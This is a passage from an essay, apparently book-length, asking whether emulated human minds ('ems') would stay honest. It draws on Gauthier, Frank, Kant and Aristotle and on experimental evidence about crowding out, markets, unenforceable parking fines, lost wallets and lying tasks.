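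Needing other people less also raises the threshold. If an em who deals with nobody gets 0.6 instead of 1/3, while cooperation is still worth 2/3, the threshold rises from 3 to 15. If she gets almost nothing without cooperation, the threshold falls towards 1.5. Self-sufficiency weakens Gauthier's argument for the same reason it weakens Hobbes's.

Inspection might not favour the kindest people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes work by the philosopher Peter Danielson, who treated players as computer programs that could read one another before they moved. Some pairs never moved, because each program was waiting for the other's choice. Danielson did write an approximate constrained maximiser that cooperated with its own copies and with programs that always cooperated, and defected against programs that always defected. But his "reciprocal cooperator", which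 defected against any program that would have cooperated regardless, did just as well in most pairings and better in one. These were simple programs playing one game, so they are weak evidence about people, but they show how transparency could put unconditionally honest people at a disadvantage. If inspectors could see that an em would never cheat anyone, even someone who cheated her, she would be an attractive target.

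Gauthier's argument has a gap. A person may benefit from being disposed to cooperate, because others will then cooperate with her, but once they have committed themselves, she benefits from cheating. The Encyclopedia's entry questions whether a player would carry out a visible intention if she benefits from ignoring it, and suggests that transparent players would do better if they could bind themselves irrevocably. Humans can seldom do this. A digital person perhaps could, by having someone else lock the relevant part of her mind, but this would fail if she could unlock it herself. Her partners would also need to know that they had inspected the mind that would act, not a more cooperative copy.

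Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument arguably applies only to a single person entering a population that follows fixed rules. If the others are also choosing their dispositions, r changes as they choose, and nobody can treat it as fixed. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier never explains how a rational agent comes to internalise the disposition. Ems who had been honest humans would already have it, so Chiotis's objection is less pressing for them than for the amoral calculators in Gauthier's theory.

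Copies of one person have a further, disputed reason to cooperate with each other. If two ems have only just separated, each can expect the other to choose as she does. If the chance that their choices match is m, then with the payoffs used above, an em who cooperates can expect 2m/3, and one who cheats can expect (1 − m) + m/3. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when m exceeds 3/4. Critics answer that her choice doesn't cause her copy's choice, and that she gains by cheating whatever the copy does. According to the Encyclopedia's entry, philosophers remain divided, and human twins cooperate more than strangers in such games, though apparently not because they reason in this way. Even if the argument is sound, it weakens as copies diverge, and it gives an em no reason to be honest with a stranger whose choices are unrelated to hers.

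### Feelings that are hard to fake

Gauthier's argument depends on people being able to recognise a trustworthy partner. The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), explained how they might do it. He imagined two people who want to open a restaurant, one to cook and the other to manage the money. The cook could take bribes from suppliers and the manager could falsify the accounts, and neither could catch the other. If both are purely self-interested, they will foresee this and never open the restaurant, but the business can succeed if both would feel too guilty to steal. Guilt makes them worth having as partners because it stops them from taking money they could have taken safely.

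A tendency to feel guilty brings this advantage only if other people can detect it. Frank therefore relied mainly on signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing, changes in the voice and the movements of facial muscles that few people can control. If anyone could put on an honest face, a prospective partner would learn nothing from seeing one. Frank did not expect cheats to disappear, because people stop checking when nearly everyone is honest, and cheating then becomes advantageous. Careful checking is worth the effort again once cheats are common.

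Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan later tested the idea. Strangers who talked for half an hour before playing a prisoner's dilemma predicted one another's choices better than chance. This supports the claim that honesty is partly visible. It doesn't show that p/q is high enough to make honesty advantageous, because people can do better than chance and still make many mistakes.

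Capraro and Halpern (2016) use a related idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments. Their "translucent" players believe that if they decide to cheat, a partner may sense their guilt and respond to it. Because cooperation here depends on the player's belief, somebody who is used to being read may behave as if she were readable even when she isn't. An em who knew that she controlled her own face would have less reason to believe that others could read her.

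As Hanson noted, ems may well have that control. An em meets other people through a rendered face and a synthesised voice, or through text, and she could have software insert a blush. Once people knew this, they would stop trusting blushes. An honest em would still feel guilty at the thought of stealing, but she could no longer show it. She would still forgo what she could gain by stealing, but she would no longer attract the business partners who used to make up for that loss.

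Switching on the feeling itself would be a more serious problem than switching on its display. Suppose an em activates her capacity for guilt before an interview, negotiates with complete sincerity, and deactivates it after signing. Even a perfect reading of her mind during the interview would show a trustworthy person. Her partners need evidence about what her mind will be like later, such as a lock on changes or a reliable record of every edit. Frank's argument could still work then, because a conscience that its owner demonstrably cannot switch off is a better guarantee than a human blush. But the guarantee would depend on whoever controls the lock, so they would have to be trustworthy too.

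### Reasons that do not depend on advantage

Immanuel Kant would have thought this whole effort misdirected. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer a fair price because it is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but his action has no moral worth because he acts from self-interest. Kant's test of an action is whether the person could consistently will that everyone act on the same principle. A man who borrows money on a promise he knows he cannot keep fails this test, because if everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises and his plan would be impossible.

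An em might narrow her principle and make false promises only where nobody can trace them. This principle fails Kant's test too, because if everyone acted on it, nobody would believe an untraceable promise. Her own chance of being found out doesn't affect the result. Kant also says that the moral law holds for all rational beings, not only for humans. If he is right, an em who can reason has the same duty to keep her word as the person she was copied from, whatever has happened to her wages or reputation.

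Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), develops Kant's view through what she calls practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. A person who thinks of herself as a doctor or a friend cannot do certain things and remain one. Her obligations come from these identities, and if she betrays a friend for money, she gives up something that made the money worth having.

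Many of these identities would be shaky for a copy whose original has kept the husband and the job. Korsgaard thinks that beneath such roles is an identity nobody can discard, that of a being who needs reasons to act, and that whoever values this in herself must value it in others. If so, an em has obligations to everyone who reasons. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso could also have a practical identity, with a code that commands him to kill. Similarly, an em who identifies wholly with her lineage could feel honour-bound to cheat outsiders for its sake. Korsgaard can reply that the Mafioso and the em are both ignoring their deeper identity, but her critics doubt the step from valuing one's own capacity for reasons to valuing everybody's, which is no easier or harder to defend for digital minds than for humans.

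Even a successful argument of this kind would show only that an em has a reason to keep an untraceable promise. Whether she keeps it depends on what motivates her. In the earlier model of promise-keeping, Kant's argument applies equally to the woman whose norm commitment was 4 and the one whose commitment was 7. With no audience or penalty, the first woman still breaks her promise, because the argument doesn't raise her commitment to 7.

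Hume thought that people ordinarily neglect their duties to others because, although they would wish to be generous, they "do not feel themselves such". Kant believed that respect for the moral law could itself move a person, but he conceded that human reason could not explain how. Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams, deny that a person has a reason to do something if no amount of clear thinking from her existing motives would lead her to do it. On Williams's view, editing out an em's conscience might remove her reason to be honest as well as her motive. On Kant's view she would still have the reason but would ignore it, so the effect on other people might be much the same.

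The difficulty persists in recent work on Gauthier. In the master's thesis *On the Possibility of Ex-Ante Constrained Maximization*, Eroğlu (2026) objects that the intuitive solutions to collective action problems don't fully capture an individual's moral motivation to work for long-term collective goals, and proposes a version of constrained maximisation to fill the gap.

An older approach starts with motive. The Encyclopedia's entry on the *Republic* describes two ways Plato might connect a well-ordered soul with just conduct. The first is that knowledge of the good might move people to act justly, but then only philosophers would be reliably moved. The second is early training, in which children learn to take pleasure in fine things and to hate shameful ones before they can understand why. Socrates expects the dispositions they acquire to last "through everything".

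Aristotle built his ethics on training of this sort. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, a just person knows what she is doing, chooses it for its own sake, and acts from a firm character formed by practice. A merely self-controlled person does the right thing while wanting to do something else. Hobbes makes a similar distinction, which is surprising given his answer to the Foole. He calls a man who refrains from injustice out of fear "guiltless" but not just. The just man scorns to owe his contentment to fraud, a quality Hobbes says is "rarely found". If it is rare, then most people with clean records owe them at least partly to their circumstances, and a scan would copy the person but not those circumstances.

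For people who do have a settled character, this is the best philosophical case that they would keep their norms when incentives change. Such a person keeps her promises because of her character rather than because an argument convinced her, so a better argument wouldn't necessarily make her or a faithful copy of her stop.

It is less clear how long it would last. Plato was confident about people who grew up in an ideal city and went on living there, and the Encyclopedia's entry stresses that those who are not philosophers keep their inner order only while their surroundings are well governed. If Aristotle is right that people become just or unjust through what they do, an em who breaks one small untraceable promise will find the next a little easier to break. A mind running 260 times as fast as a human brain would get 260 years of practice at honesty or cheating in one calendar year.

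## Payment and market competition

In Hanson's economy, customers would pay an em by the task, at rates close to what it costs to run her. The earlier model of promise-keeping assumes that a new fee or fine changes the total but not the moral terms. Economists usually assume this too. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call the assumption separability in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), which reviews experiments that test it. If the assumption is wrong, paying for a good deed or fining a bad one can crowd out the motive that already produced good conduct.

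The review begins with a story from the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked at the White House in the early 1950s. Staff often stayed late on Friday and came back on Saturday morning without complaint, because the work made them feel important. After the President ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, Saturday meetings virtually disappeared. The pay may have weakened the staff's sense of service, or chairmen may have stopped calling meetings that now cost money. Experiments are better than anecdotes at separating such explanations.

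### Two forms of crowding out

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish a categorical loss, which the mere presence of an incentive causes, from a marginal loss, which grows with the incentive's size. Suppose a woman helps her neighbours for 10 hours a month, 4 because she benefits too and 6 out of goodwill. Suppose also that each £1 an hour would add one hour if her goodwill stayed the same. A simplified version of their model then gives, for any payment above zero,

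hours = 4 + pay + 6 × (1 − c − m × pay).

Here c is the share of her goodwill that a payment of any size destroys, and m is the further share that each pound destroys. The table compares a categorical loss (c = 1/3, m = 0) with a marginal one (c = 0, m = 1/15).

| Pay per hour | Hours with goodwill intact | Hours with a categorical loss | Hours with a marginal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
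| £1 | 11 | 9 | 10.6 |
| £5 | 15 | 13 | 13 |

If the loss is categorical, £1 an hour is worse than no payment, because it removes two hours of her goodwill and buys only one hour of help. At £5, both forms give 13 hours. A manager would call the increase from 10 hours a success and wouldn't notice that a third of her goodwill had gone. An incentive can therefore work as intended and still crowd out a motive. To detect the loss, researchers need to know what people would have done with their goodwill intact.

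Irlenbusch and Ruchala had 192 German students contribute to a common project, in some groups with a bonus for whoever gave most. A purely selfish player would have contributed 25 units with no bonus, 30 with a low one and 50 with a high one. The students averaged 37.0, 38.3 and 53.1. Their contributions rose, but the excess over the selfish level shrank from 12.0 units to 8.3 and then to 3.1. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that having a bonus at all removed 21 per cent of the original excess, and that each further unit of bonus raised contributions by 0.31 units when it should have raised them by 0.42. They based these estimates on a straight line through two points, so the split between the effect of having a bonus and the effect of its size is rough.

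### Why an incentive can weaken a motive

An incentive can reveal something unwelcome about the person who sets it, such as distrust of the people it applies to. In an experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach, an "investor" sent money to a "trustee", the experimenters tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to return. Some investors could threaten a fine if the trustee returned too little. Trustees returned less under the threat, and they returned more when an investor could have threatened them but chose not to. Only a third of investors gave up the threat, and they earned 50 per cent more than those who used it. After the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days, the number of sick days that firefighters claimed roughly doubled, from 6,432 to 13,431 a year. Distrust may also explain this increase.

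Payment can also change how people see a situation. People said they would be less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a small payment than for nothing, although a moderate payment made them more willing. A small fee seems to make people see the favour as a badly paid job. Incentives can also take away people's sense of acting freely. Children under two eagerly fetched objects that an adult couldn't reach, but they helped 40 per cent less after experimenters had rewarded their help with a toy.

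These effects are reactions to a situation, and they could disappear with the incentive. Hwang and Bowles model a slower effect on what people learn. Onlookers can't be sure of a paid helper's motives, so civic-minded people look rarer than they are. If people tend to copy whatever seems common, this mistake can spread selfishness. Suppose 60 people in 100 are civic-minded, but because of the fee observers recognise only 40 of them. Conformity, which used to favour the civic-minded, now favours the selfish because they appear to be the majority. The fee also makes helping less of a sacrifice, which works the other way, so the population may end up more or less civic-minded than before. A short experiment can't show a process this slow, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect, such as effects that last after an incentive has gone.

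Bowles and Polanía-Reyes collected fifty studies of over 26,000 people in 36 countries. In 49 per cent of the studies, a change in how people understood the situation could explain the crowding out. Bad news about the person setting the incentive could explain it in 29 per cent, resistance to control in 25 per cent and learning in 18 per cent, with some studies fitting more than one explanation. In 31 per cent, incentives strengthened pro-social motives, which economists call crowding in. These figures count studies, not the size of any effect. The experiments involved sharing or contributing to a common good, so participants always had some goodwill to lose. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes acknowledge that the experiments reveal little about how incentives affect shopping or cleaning hotel rooms.

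### Fines at day-care centres

The best-known field experiment on crowding out took place in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. Gneezy and Rustichini (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000) recorded late arrivals for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres introduce a fine. A parent who came more than ten minutes late owed 10 shekels, about $2.70 at the time, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centre's owner kept the money, and the teacher got nothing extra. After twelve weeks the centres cancelled the fine without giving a reason, and Gneezy and Rustichini kept counting late arrivals for four more weeks.

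| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres with a fine, rising gradually over the first few weeks, and stayed high after the fine ended. The average was higher after the fine (18.7) than during it (16.4), mostly because of the slow start. Lateness in the last weeks of the fine was about the same as afterwards.

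Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot rule out either. In one, parents had seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned her time into a service they could buy without guilt, and they still saw it that way after the fine was cancelled. In the other, parents were selfish all along. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who were often late, and they feared a drastic penalty, such as their child's expulsion. They inferred from the small fine that the owner was lenient, and cancelling it didn't make her seem any stricter.

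In the terms of the promise-keeping model, either the parents' norm commitment fell or they revised their estimate of the penalty, and records of lateness aren't enough to tell which. The selfish explanation accounts more easily for what happened after the fine ended, because parents would still know what they had learned about the owner. Gneezy and Rustichini need an extra norm to explain it. But they also report an experiment in which the selfish explanation is less plausible. They paid students a flat fee to answer fifty IQ questions and promised some of them a bonus for each correct answer. Students promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than students who weren't told about a bonus.

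The Haifa result also does not show that fines generally fail. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. A French city that later fined parents for collecting their children late did not get the Haifa result. It had included parents in the planning and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude the child as a last resort. We cannot tell which of these differences mattered, but parents there would have struggled to see the fine as a cheap babysitting fee.

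### Rewards for blood donors

The dispute about crowding out began with *The Gift Relationship* (1971), in which the social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors encourages a "market mentality" and undermines the values that lead people to give. Few economists believed him. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think this doubt was reasonable, since there was little hard evidence at the time that such values affected behaviour much, and even less that payment weakened them. Health authorities were more receptive. According to *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2013), the World Health Organization's guidelines had been based for nearly forty years on the assumption that rewards reduce both the quantity and the safety of donated blood.

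Evidence that Lacetera and colleagues gathered from real blood drives contradicted the guidelines. Freakonomics quotes their main results in *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?* Of 19 rewards, ranging from gift cards to a day off work, all but a free cholesterol test increased donations, and more valuable rewards had larger effects. None of the 15 rewards with safety data had a detectable effect on the safety of the blood. A paid day off in Italy increased annual donations by 40 per cent, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research*. Macis attributes the conflict with earlier findings to the methods behind them. Earlier researchers relied on uncontrolled studies and later on surveys and hypothetical questions, but people who say that payment would put them off may well donate anyway.

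Some of the increase came from donors changing where or when they gave. The same three economists studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross drives, and the abstract that Blattman reprints in *Markets in bloody everything* attributes a substantial part of the gain to donors who left neighbouring drives that offered no reward. *Rewarding Altruism*, by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, reports a field experiment with nearly 100,000 people. Donations fell briefly after the offer ended because people had timed their donations to get the reward, but the offer also led people to bring others along.

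*The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, reports a trial in Argentina that bears on the claim that any payment does harm. The trial tested whether information, social recognition and rewards of different sizes increased blood donations. Only the more valuable rewards did, and they did not make the blood less safe or usable. The weak effect of small rewards could mean that any payment reduces goodwill, but it is equally consistent with people not bothering to give blood for very little.

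These studies refute the prediction that rewards reduce the supply of blood. They are weaker evidence about motives, because people can do more even as their goodwill falls, like the woman in the earlier example, who worked more hours when hers fell by a third. Behavior after an incentive ends is more informative, and in this respect the blood studies differ from the Haifa study. Lacetera and colleagues found no lasting effect on donations, as one would expect if donors' goodwill had survived. A gift card from the Red Cross may also seem more like thanks than a price, and a rewarded donor still helps a stranger. A Haifa parent who paid the fine, by contrast, could believe he owed the teacher nothing more.

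### Incentives that strengthen a norm

Juan Camilo Cárdenas found crowding in among rural Colombians who depended on shared natural resources. Villagers in his experiment chose how much to extract from a common pool, where each person gained by taking more but the group lost. With no penalty, they extracted 44 per cent less than selfish players would have. With a small fine for taking too much, they extracted 55 per cent less than selfish players facing the same fine would have. A larger fine had almost no further effect. If the villagers had been responding to the cost, the larger fine should have mattered more. Cárdenas concluded that the fine drew their attention to the harm that overuse did to everyone.

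Bowles's later book, *The Moral Economy*, proposes combining incentives with moral appeals, as Kranton (2019) notes in a review. People subject to the Colombian and French fines were told whom their conduct was hurting, whereas the Haifa notice stated only that some parents had been coming late and what the fine would be. An em's employer could choose either approach. If it charged her for every minute she kept a colleague waiting, she might treat the delay as something she had bought. If it gave the money to the colleague and explained to her how the delay had harmed him, she might become more punctual than the charge alone would make her.

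### Trading a mouse's life

People in a market also compete or bargain over a price, and doing so may affect their morals separately from being paid. Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this in Bonn with surplus laboratory mice that were due to be killed. They showed participants how a mouse dies from gas. Some participants then chose alone between receiving €10 and saving a mouse. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In a third version, described in Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013), seven buyers and nine sellers traded in one market.

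Among people who decided alone, 46 per cent accepted the €10. In the two-person market, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. In the larger market, the figure was 76 per cent and the average price fell to €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). Falk and Szech concluded that markets lower moral values. The falling price is poor evidence for that, because nine sellers faced seven buyers. At least two sellers had to go without a deal, and they would also undercut each other when selling ordinary goods such as coffee mugs. *Markets Tempt*, a blog post that quotes the paper, reports that 22 per cent of traders in the small market and 24 per cent in the large one never traded.

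The difference between 46 and 72 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who chose alone did so once, while the traders bargained over ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of the market from that of repetition. Their participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Of 62 other people asked how most people would judge taking the money, 61 expected disapproval. In the market versions, two people bargained over how to split the 20 francs. In the others, one person decided which splits to accept, and a passive partner received the rest. Both kinds were run with either one round or ten. The table gives the share of people who were willing, at least once, to give up the donation for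 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bartling and colleagues reproduced Falk and Szech's result almost exactly when they made the same comparison, between a single decision and ten rounds of bargaining. When they held the number of rounds constant, the market made no significant difference. They conclude that repetition explains the result in their experiment and probably explains Falk and Szech's too, but they don't claim that markets never erode morals.

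Part of the effect of repetition arises because both teams classified each person by the lowest price they accepted in any round, so more rounds gave each person more chances to accept a low price. If people had an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so in each round, 65 per cent would do so at least once in ten rounds. Using each person's median price instead removes most of this problem, and the shares for ten rounds fall to about 57 per cent with or without a market. That is still well above 41 per cent, so repetition probably also has a real effect.

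Average conduct was stable across the ten rounds, so people's standards didn't steadily wear down. Among those deciding alone, about 40 per cent named the same price every time, and they were no less moral than people who decided once. The others varied their price. In their best round, they too matched the people who decided once, but in their worst, nearly 90 per cent gave up the donation for 10 francs or less. Bartling and colleagues suggest this may be moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel entitled to a lapse, but they are cautious because they hadn't designed the experiment to test it.

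For digital persons, repetition may matter more than the supposed effect of markets. An em paid by the task might meet the same temptation thousands of times, and a single breach could ruin a client. Copying could also multiply moral licensing. If an em gives generously to charity and then makes a thousand copies of herself, each copy remembers the gift and might feel entitled to one lapse because of it.

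### Forty-five experiments on competition

An experiment on competition can measure morality by whether people cheat, how much they donate or whether they let a mouse die, and the choice of measure might determine the result. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested how much this choice matters. They invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, randomly selected 50 of the 95 designs they received, and ran the 45 that the teams finished programming. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to the designs. Because they registered their analysis in advance and reported every design, the pooled result doesn't depend on which studies got published.

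In one design, people received £0.10 for each puzzle they reported solving, and nobody checked their reports before payment. In the competitive version, they received another £0.70 if they reported solving more than a randomly chosen rival. In a second design, the fastest of 25 people at a dull task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. A third design awarded symbolic medals and measured how people then affected other players' earnings.

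Competition made behaviour slightly less moral on average, with a pooled effect of −0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the competitive condition would behave worse than one from the control condition about 52 times in 100. This may slightly overstate the effect, because dropout rates differed between the two conditions in four designs, and the estimate for the remaining 41 was −0.066. Huber and colleagues found no clear effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly, though a small effect would be easy to miss with half the data.

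Results differed between designs by more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve moral behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Neither the type of behaviour measured (cheating, generosity or donations) nor the presence of prize money explained much of the variation. Even a well-run experiment therefore can't settle the general question if it uses only one design. This applies both to the experiment with mice and to Bartling and colleagues' finding that the market made no difference.

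The 45 designs still leave out most of what competition involves for people whose livelihoods depend on it. Participants competed online for small sums against strangers they never dealt with again. None of them risked losing a job or had spent years competing with rivals who were getting ahead by cheating.

### Fairness in societies that trade

Comparisons between whole societies cover much longer periods. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) had people in fifteen populations, including foragers, herders and farmers, divide money with anonymous strangers. They measured market integration by the share of a household's food that it bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. People in more market-integrated societies offered strangers more. Members of a world religion also made fairer offers in some of the games.

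One explanation is that people who buy food from strangers need norms for dealing with them. A family that grows its own food and trades only with relatives can rely on kinship and long acquaintance. As trade with outsiders grows, communities that treat outsiders fairly attract more of it, and children there grow up expecting people to treat strangers fairly. But Bartling and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational, and the cause could run the other way, since people who already treat strangers fairly will find it easier to establish markets.

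To try to narrow down the cause, the economist Benjamin Enke studied the folklore of more than 900 pre-industrial groups in *Market Exposure and Human Morality* (2023). He found that groups with money and trade between communities told more stories about helping others, trust, and emotions such as guilt. He also compared neighbouring groups, and used nearness to old trade routes to find differences in trade that the groups' morals hadn't caused. This makes it more plausible that trade affected morals, though trade routes also bring foreign ideas, which could have had the same effect. Folklore is also indirect evidence of how people behaved, because people may tell stories about honesty where cheating is a problem.

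These findings are compatible with the slight harm that Huber and colleagues measured. A competitive task tempts people who already have their norms, while generations of trade may affect which norms children learn. The kind of competition can also differ. In a town with many bakers, a baker who cheats loses customers to the others, so competition rewards honesty, but in the puzzle experiment, people who exaggerated their scores were more likely to win.

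### Ems paid at the cost of running them

A faithful copy would inherit the human reactions to payment, including crowding out. In several of the experiments that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite, people with stronger pro-social motives lost more of them, so a conscientious em might be affected more than a selfish one. The effect would probably be small in ordinary contract work, which her original also did for money. Unpaid help at work, such as warning a stranger about a mistake or answering a colleague's question, would be more vulnerable. If an em can see what each minute of her running time costs, she can also see what each favour costs, even when nobody is charged for it.

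On the other hand, the Haifa parents and the toddlers reacted to a change. Their relationship had been unpaid, and they took the incentive as a sign that it no longer was. An em who has seen the cost of every minute for a subjective century may learn nothing from seeing it again, and salaried nurses can care about their patients even though everyone knows they are paid. The first period could be the worst, when copies who remember doing favours for nothing find that their time now has a price.

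People who sell weapons or opioids can tell themselves that somebody else would make the sale if they refused. For a human worker, this excuse is often partly wrong, because her refusal causes delay and her replacement might also refuse. The excuse is stronger for an em whose employer can replace her with a copy within minutes, since the copy could be a version of her from that morning, before she had any doubts. But if the copies reason alike, the replacement will probably refuse too, and the employer may have to hire from another lineage.

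The evidence from trading societies is only partly reassuring. An em would buy everything she needs to stay alive, which would put her at the top of Henrich and colleagues' scale, but most people scanned in a rich country would already be near the top. Their copies would start with the norms of a market society, and there is no reason to expect more trade to make them even fairer.

These studies differ most from Hanson's economy in their stakes. A student in Zurich who gave up 20 francs to fund an operation still went home with her participation fee. An em on a subsistence wage who turned down a dishonest job could lose her hardware, which is far more pressure than an experimenter could ethically apply. Scaling up the small effect in Huber and colleagues' experiments to match these stakes wouldn't give a usable estimate, because they didn't vary the stakes within a design. The em would also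 have more to lose if a client caught her cheating and stopped hiring her. Whether she had more reason to cheat or to stay honest would depend on how soon her next loan payment was due and how quickly clients found out.

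## Being watched, punished and remembered

A client who discovers that an em has cheated him can stop hiring her, warn other clients or take her to court. Digital life could make these responses useless, for instance if the em no longer exists by the time he finds out, or it could make them almost certain. United Nations diplomats in the late 1990s provide evidence of how people behave when a rule can't be enforced against them. About 1,700 of them worked in Manhattan, and diplomatic immunity meant that the city could not force them to pay parking fines.

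### Diplomats who could ignore parking tickets

Until late 2002, United Nations diplomats in New York could park illegally without paying fines, because diplomatic immunity prevented the city from collecting them. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left over 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth more than $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, typically across somebody's driveway or shop entrance, which inconvenienced other people. Like the wearer of the ring of Gyges, diplomats could escape punishment, but everyone could still see their cars.

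Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared the parking records of diplomatic missions from 149 countries. Most of the missions were within a mile of the UN, so their staff faced much the same shortage of spaces, and none of them had to pay fines. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid violations each per year and Egypt's averaged 141, while diplomats from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had practically none. Penalties therefore can't have been the only thing keeping diplomats honest.

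Fisman and Miguel then compared each country's violations with an index of how corrupt experts and investors considered it to be. Moving from Nigeria's score to Norway's was associated with about 80 per cent fewer violations. Neither national income, region nor government pay explained the difference. The pattern was similar for violations late at night and well away from the UN, when the diplomats were probably not working. But the index predicted violations only loosely, with a raw correlation of just 0.18 between a country's score and its violations per diplomat. Kuwait had the worst record despite scoring as less corrupt than average, while Colombia had no violations despite scoring as more corrupt than average.

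In October 2002 the State Department allowed the city to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with three or more unpaid tickets. The city made an example of vehicles from 30 countries, and violations immediately fell by about 98 per cent. Kuwait's average dropped from 249 a year to 0.15.

The clean records before 2002 support the view that norms persist. Norwegian diplomats had learned to obey parking rules in a country that enforced them, and they kept obeying them in a city that couldn't. The later collapse in violations supports the view that incentives govern conduct, because officials with the same upbringing as before changed their behaviour as soon as violations were penalised. Fisman and Miguel judge that enforcement had a larger effect than the differences in norms between countries. As in the promise-keeping model, a large enough penalty hid the differences in norm commitment.

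Even good norms seem to have weakened with time. Diplomats committed more violations the longer they stayed in New York, and the increase was proportionally fastest among those from the least corrupt countries, who started with very few. Almost all of that group's increase came before the crackdown. Fisman and Miguel suggest that diplomats gradually learned what they could get away with, from their own experience or colleagues' stories. The size of the effect is unclear. Fisman and Miguel report an increase of 8.4 per cent for each extra month, but their regression table lists time as a logarithm, which would make the increase only about 6 per cent for each doubling of a diplomat's stay. The difference between countries in how fast violations rose was also no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with himself.

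Fear of trouble at home might also explain the clean records. A Norwegian diplomat with many parking tickets could have worried about press coverage or her next posting. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, most of them about the problem in general. Diplomats who offended early also didn't leave their posts any sooner. Fisman and Miguel admit that neither check is conclusive. If the Norwegian behaved well to protect her career, her restraint is poor evidence about how an em with no home government would behave.

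### Lost wallets

Alain Cohn and colleagues tested honesty with temptations of different sizes in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019). According to the abstract, they turned in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. The Economist reports that a research assistant walked into a building such as a bank, museum or police station, gave a transparent card case to an employee at reception, said he had found it in the street, and hurried out. The team then waited to see whether the employee would contact the owner.

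According to the University of Michigan, 40 per cent of employees reported a wallet that contained no money, 51 per cent reported one with a small sum and 72 per cent reported one with a large sum. Cohn and colleagues tried the large sum in only three countries, so the 72 per cent isn't directly comparable with the worldwide figures, but employees were more likely to report a wallet with money than one without in 38 of the 40 countries. The University of Zurich reports that many of the academic economists and members of the public the researchers surveyed predicted the opposite, that people would return fewer wallets as the amount of money rose.

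Cohn and colleagues think two motives explain the result. People cared about the owner, who had more to lose from a full wallet, and they didn't want to see themselves as thieves, which is harder to avoid after pocketing a large sum. Both motives are part of the person, so an accurate scan would preserve them. But the employees could also have been identified, because each had accepted the wallet at work from somebody who had seen their face. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, adds that the person handing in the wallet appeared to have decided against keeping it, which may have prompted employees to be honest too.

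### Lies that nobody can check

Experiments can test whether people lie when nobody is watching. In the most common design, introduced by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and the experimenter pays in proportion to the number reported. Nobody else can tell whether a particular participant lied, so researchers can only compare the whole group's reports with what a fair die would produce.

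Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies of this kind, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 is the average report of an honest group and 1 is the highest-paying report, the average was 0.234. If a die paid $1 for each spot reported, an honest group would average $3.50, a group that always reported a six would average $6, and a group with the average score would earn about $4.09 per person. On average, people gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

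That doesn't mean three-quarters of people told the truth. *The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, analysed over 550 experiments of four types and estimated how many participants lied at all.

| Task | How a participant can lie | Estimated share who lied |
|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver game | Tell another player that the worse option will pay him more | 51% |
| Die roll | Report a higher number | 52% at most |
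| Matrix task | Claim to have solved more number puzzles | 48% |
| Coin flip | Report the winning side | 30% |

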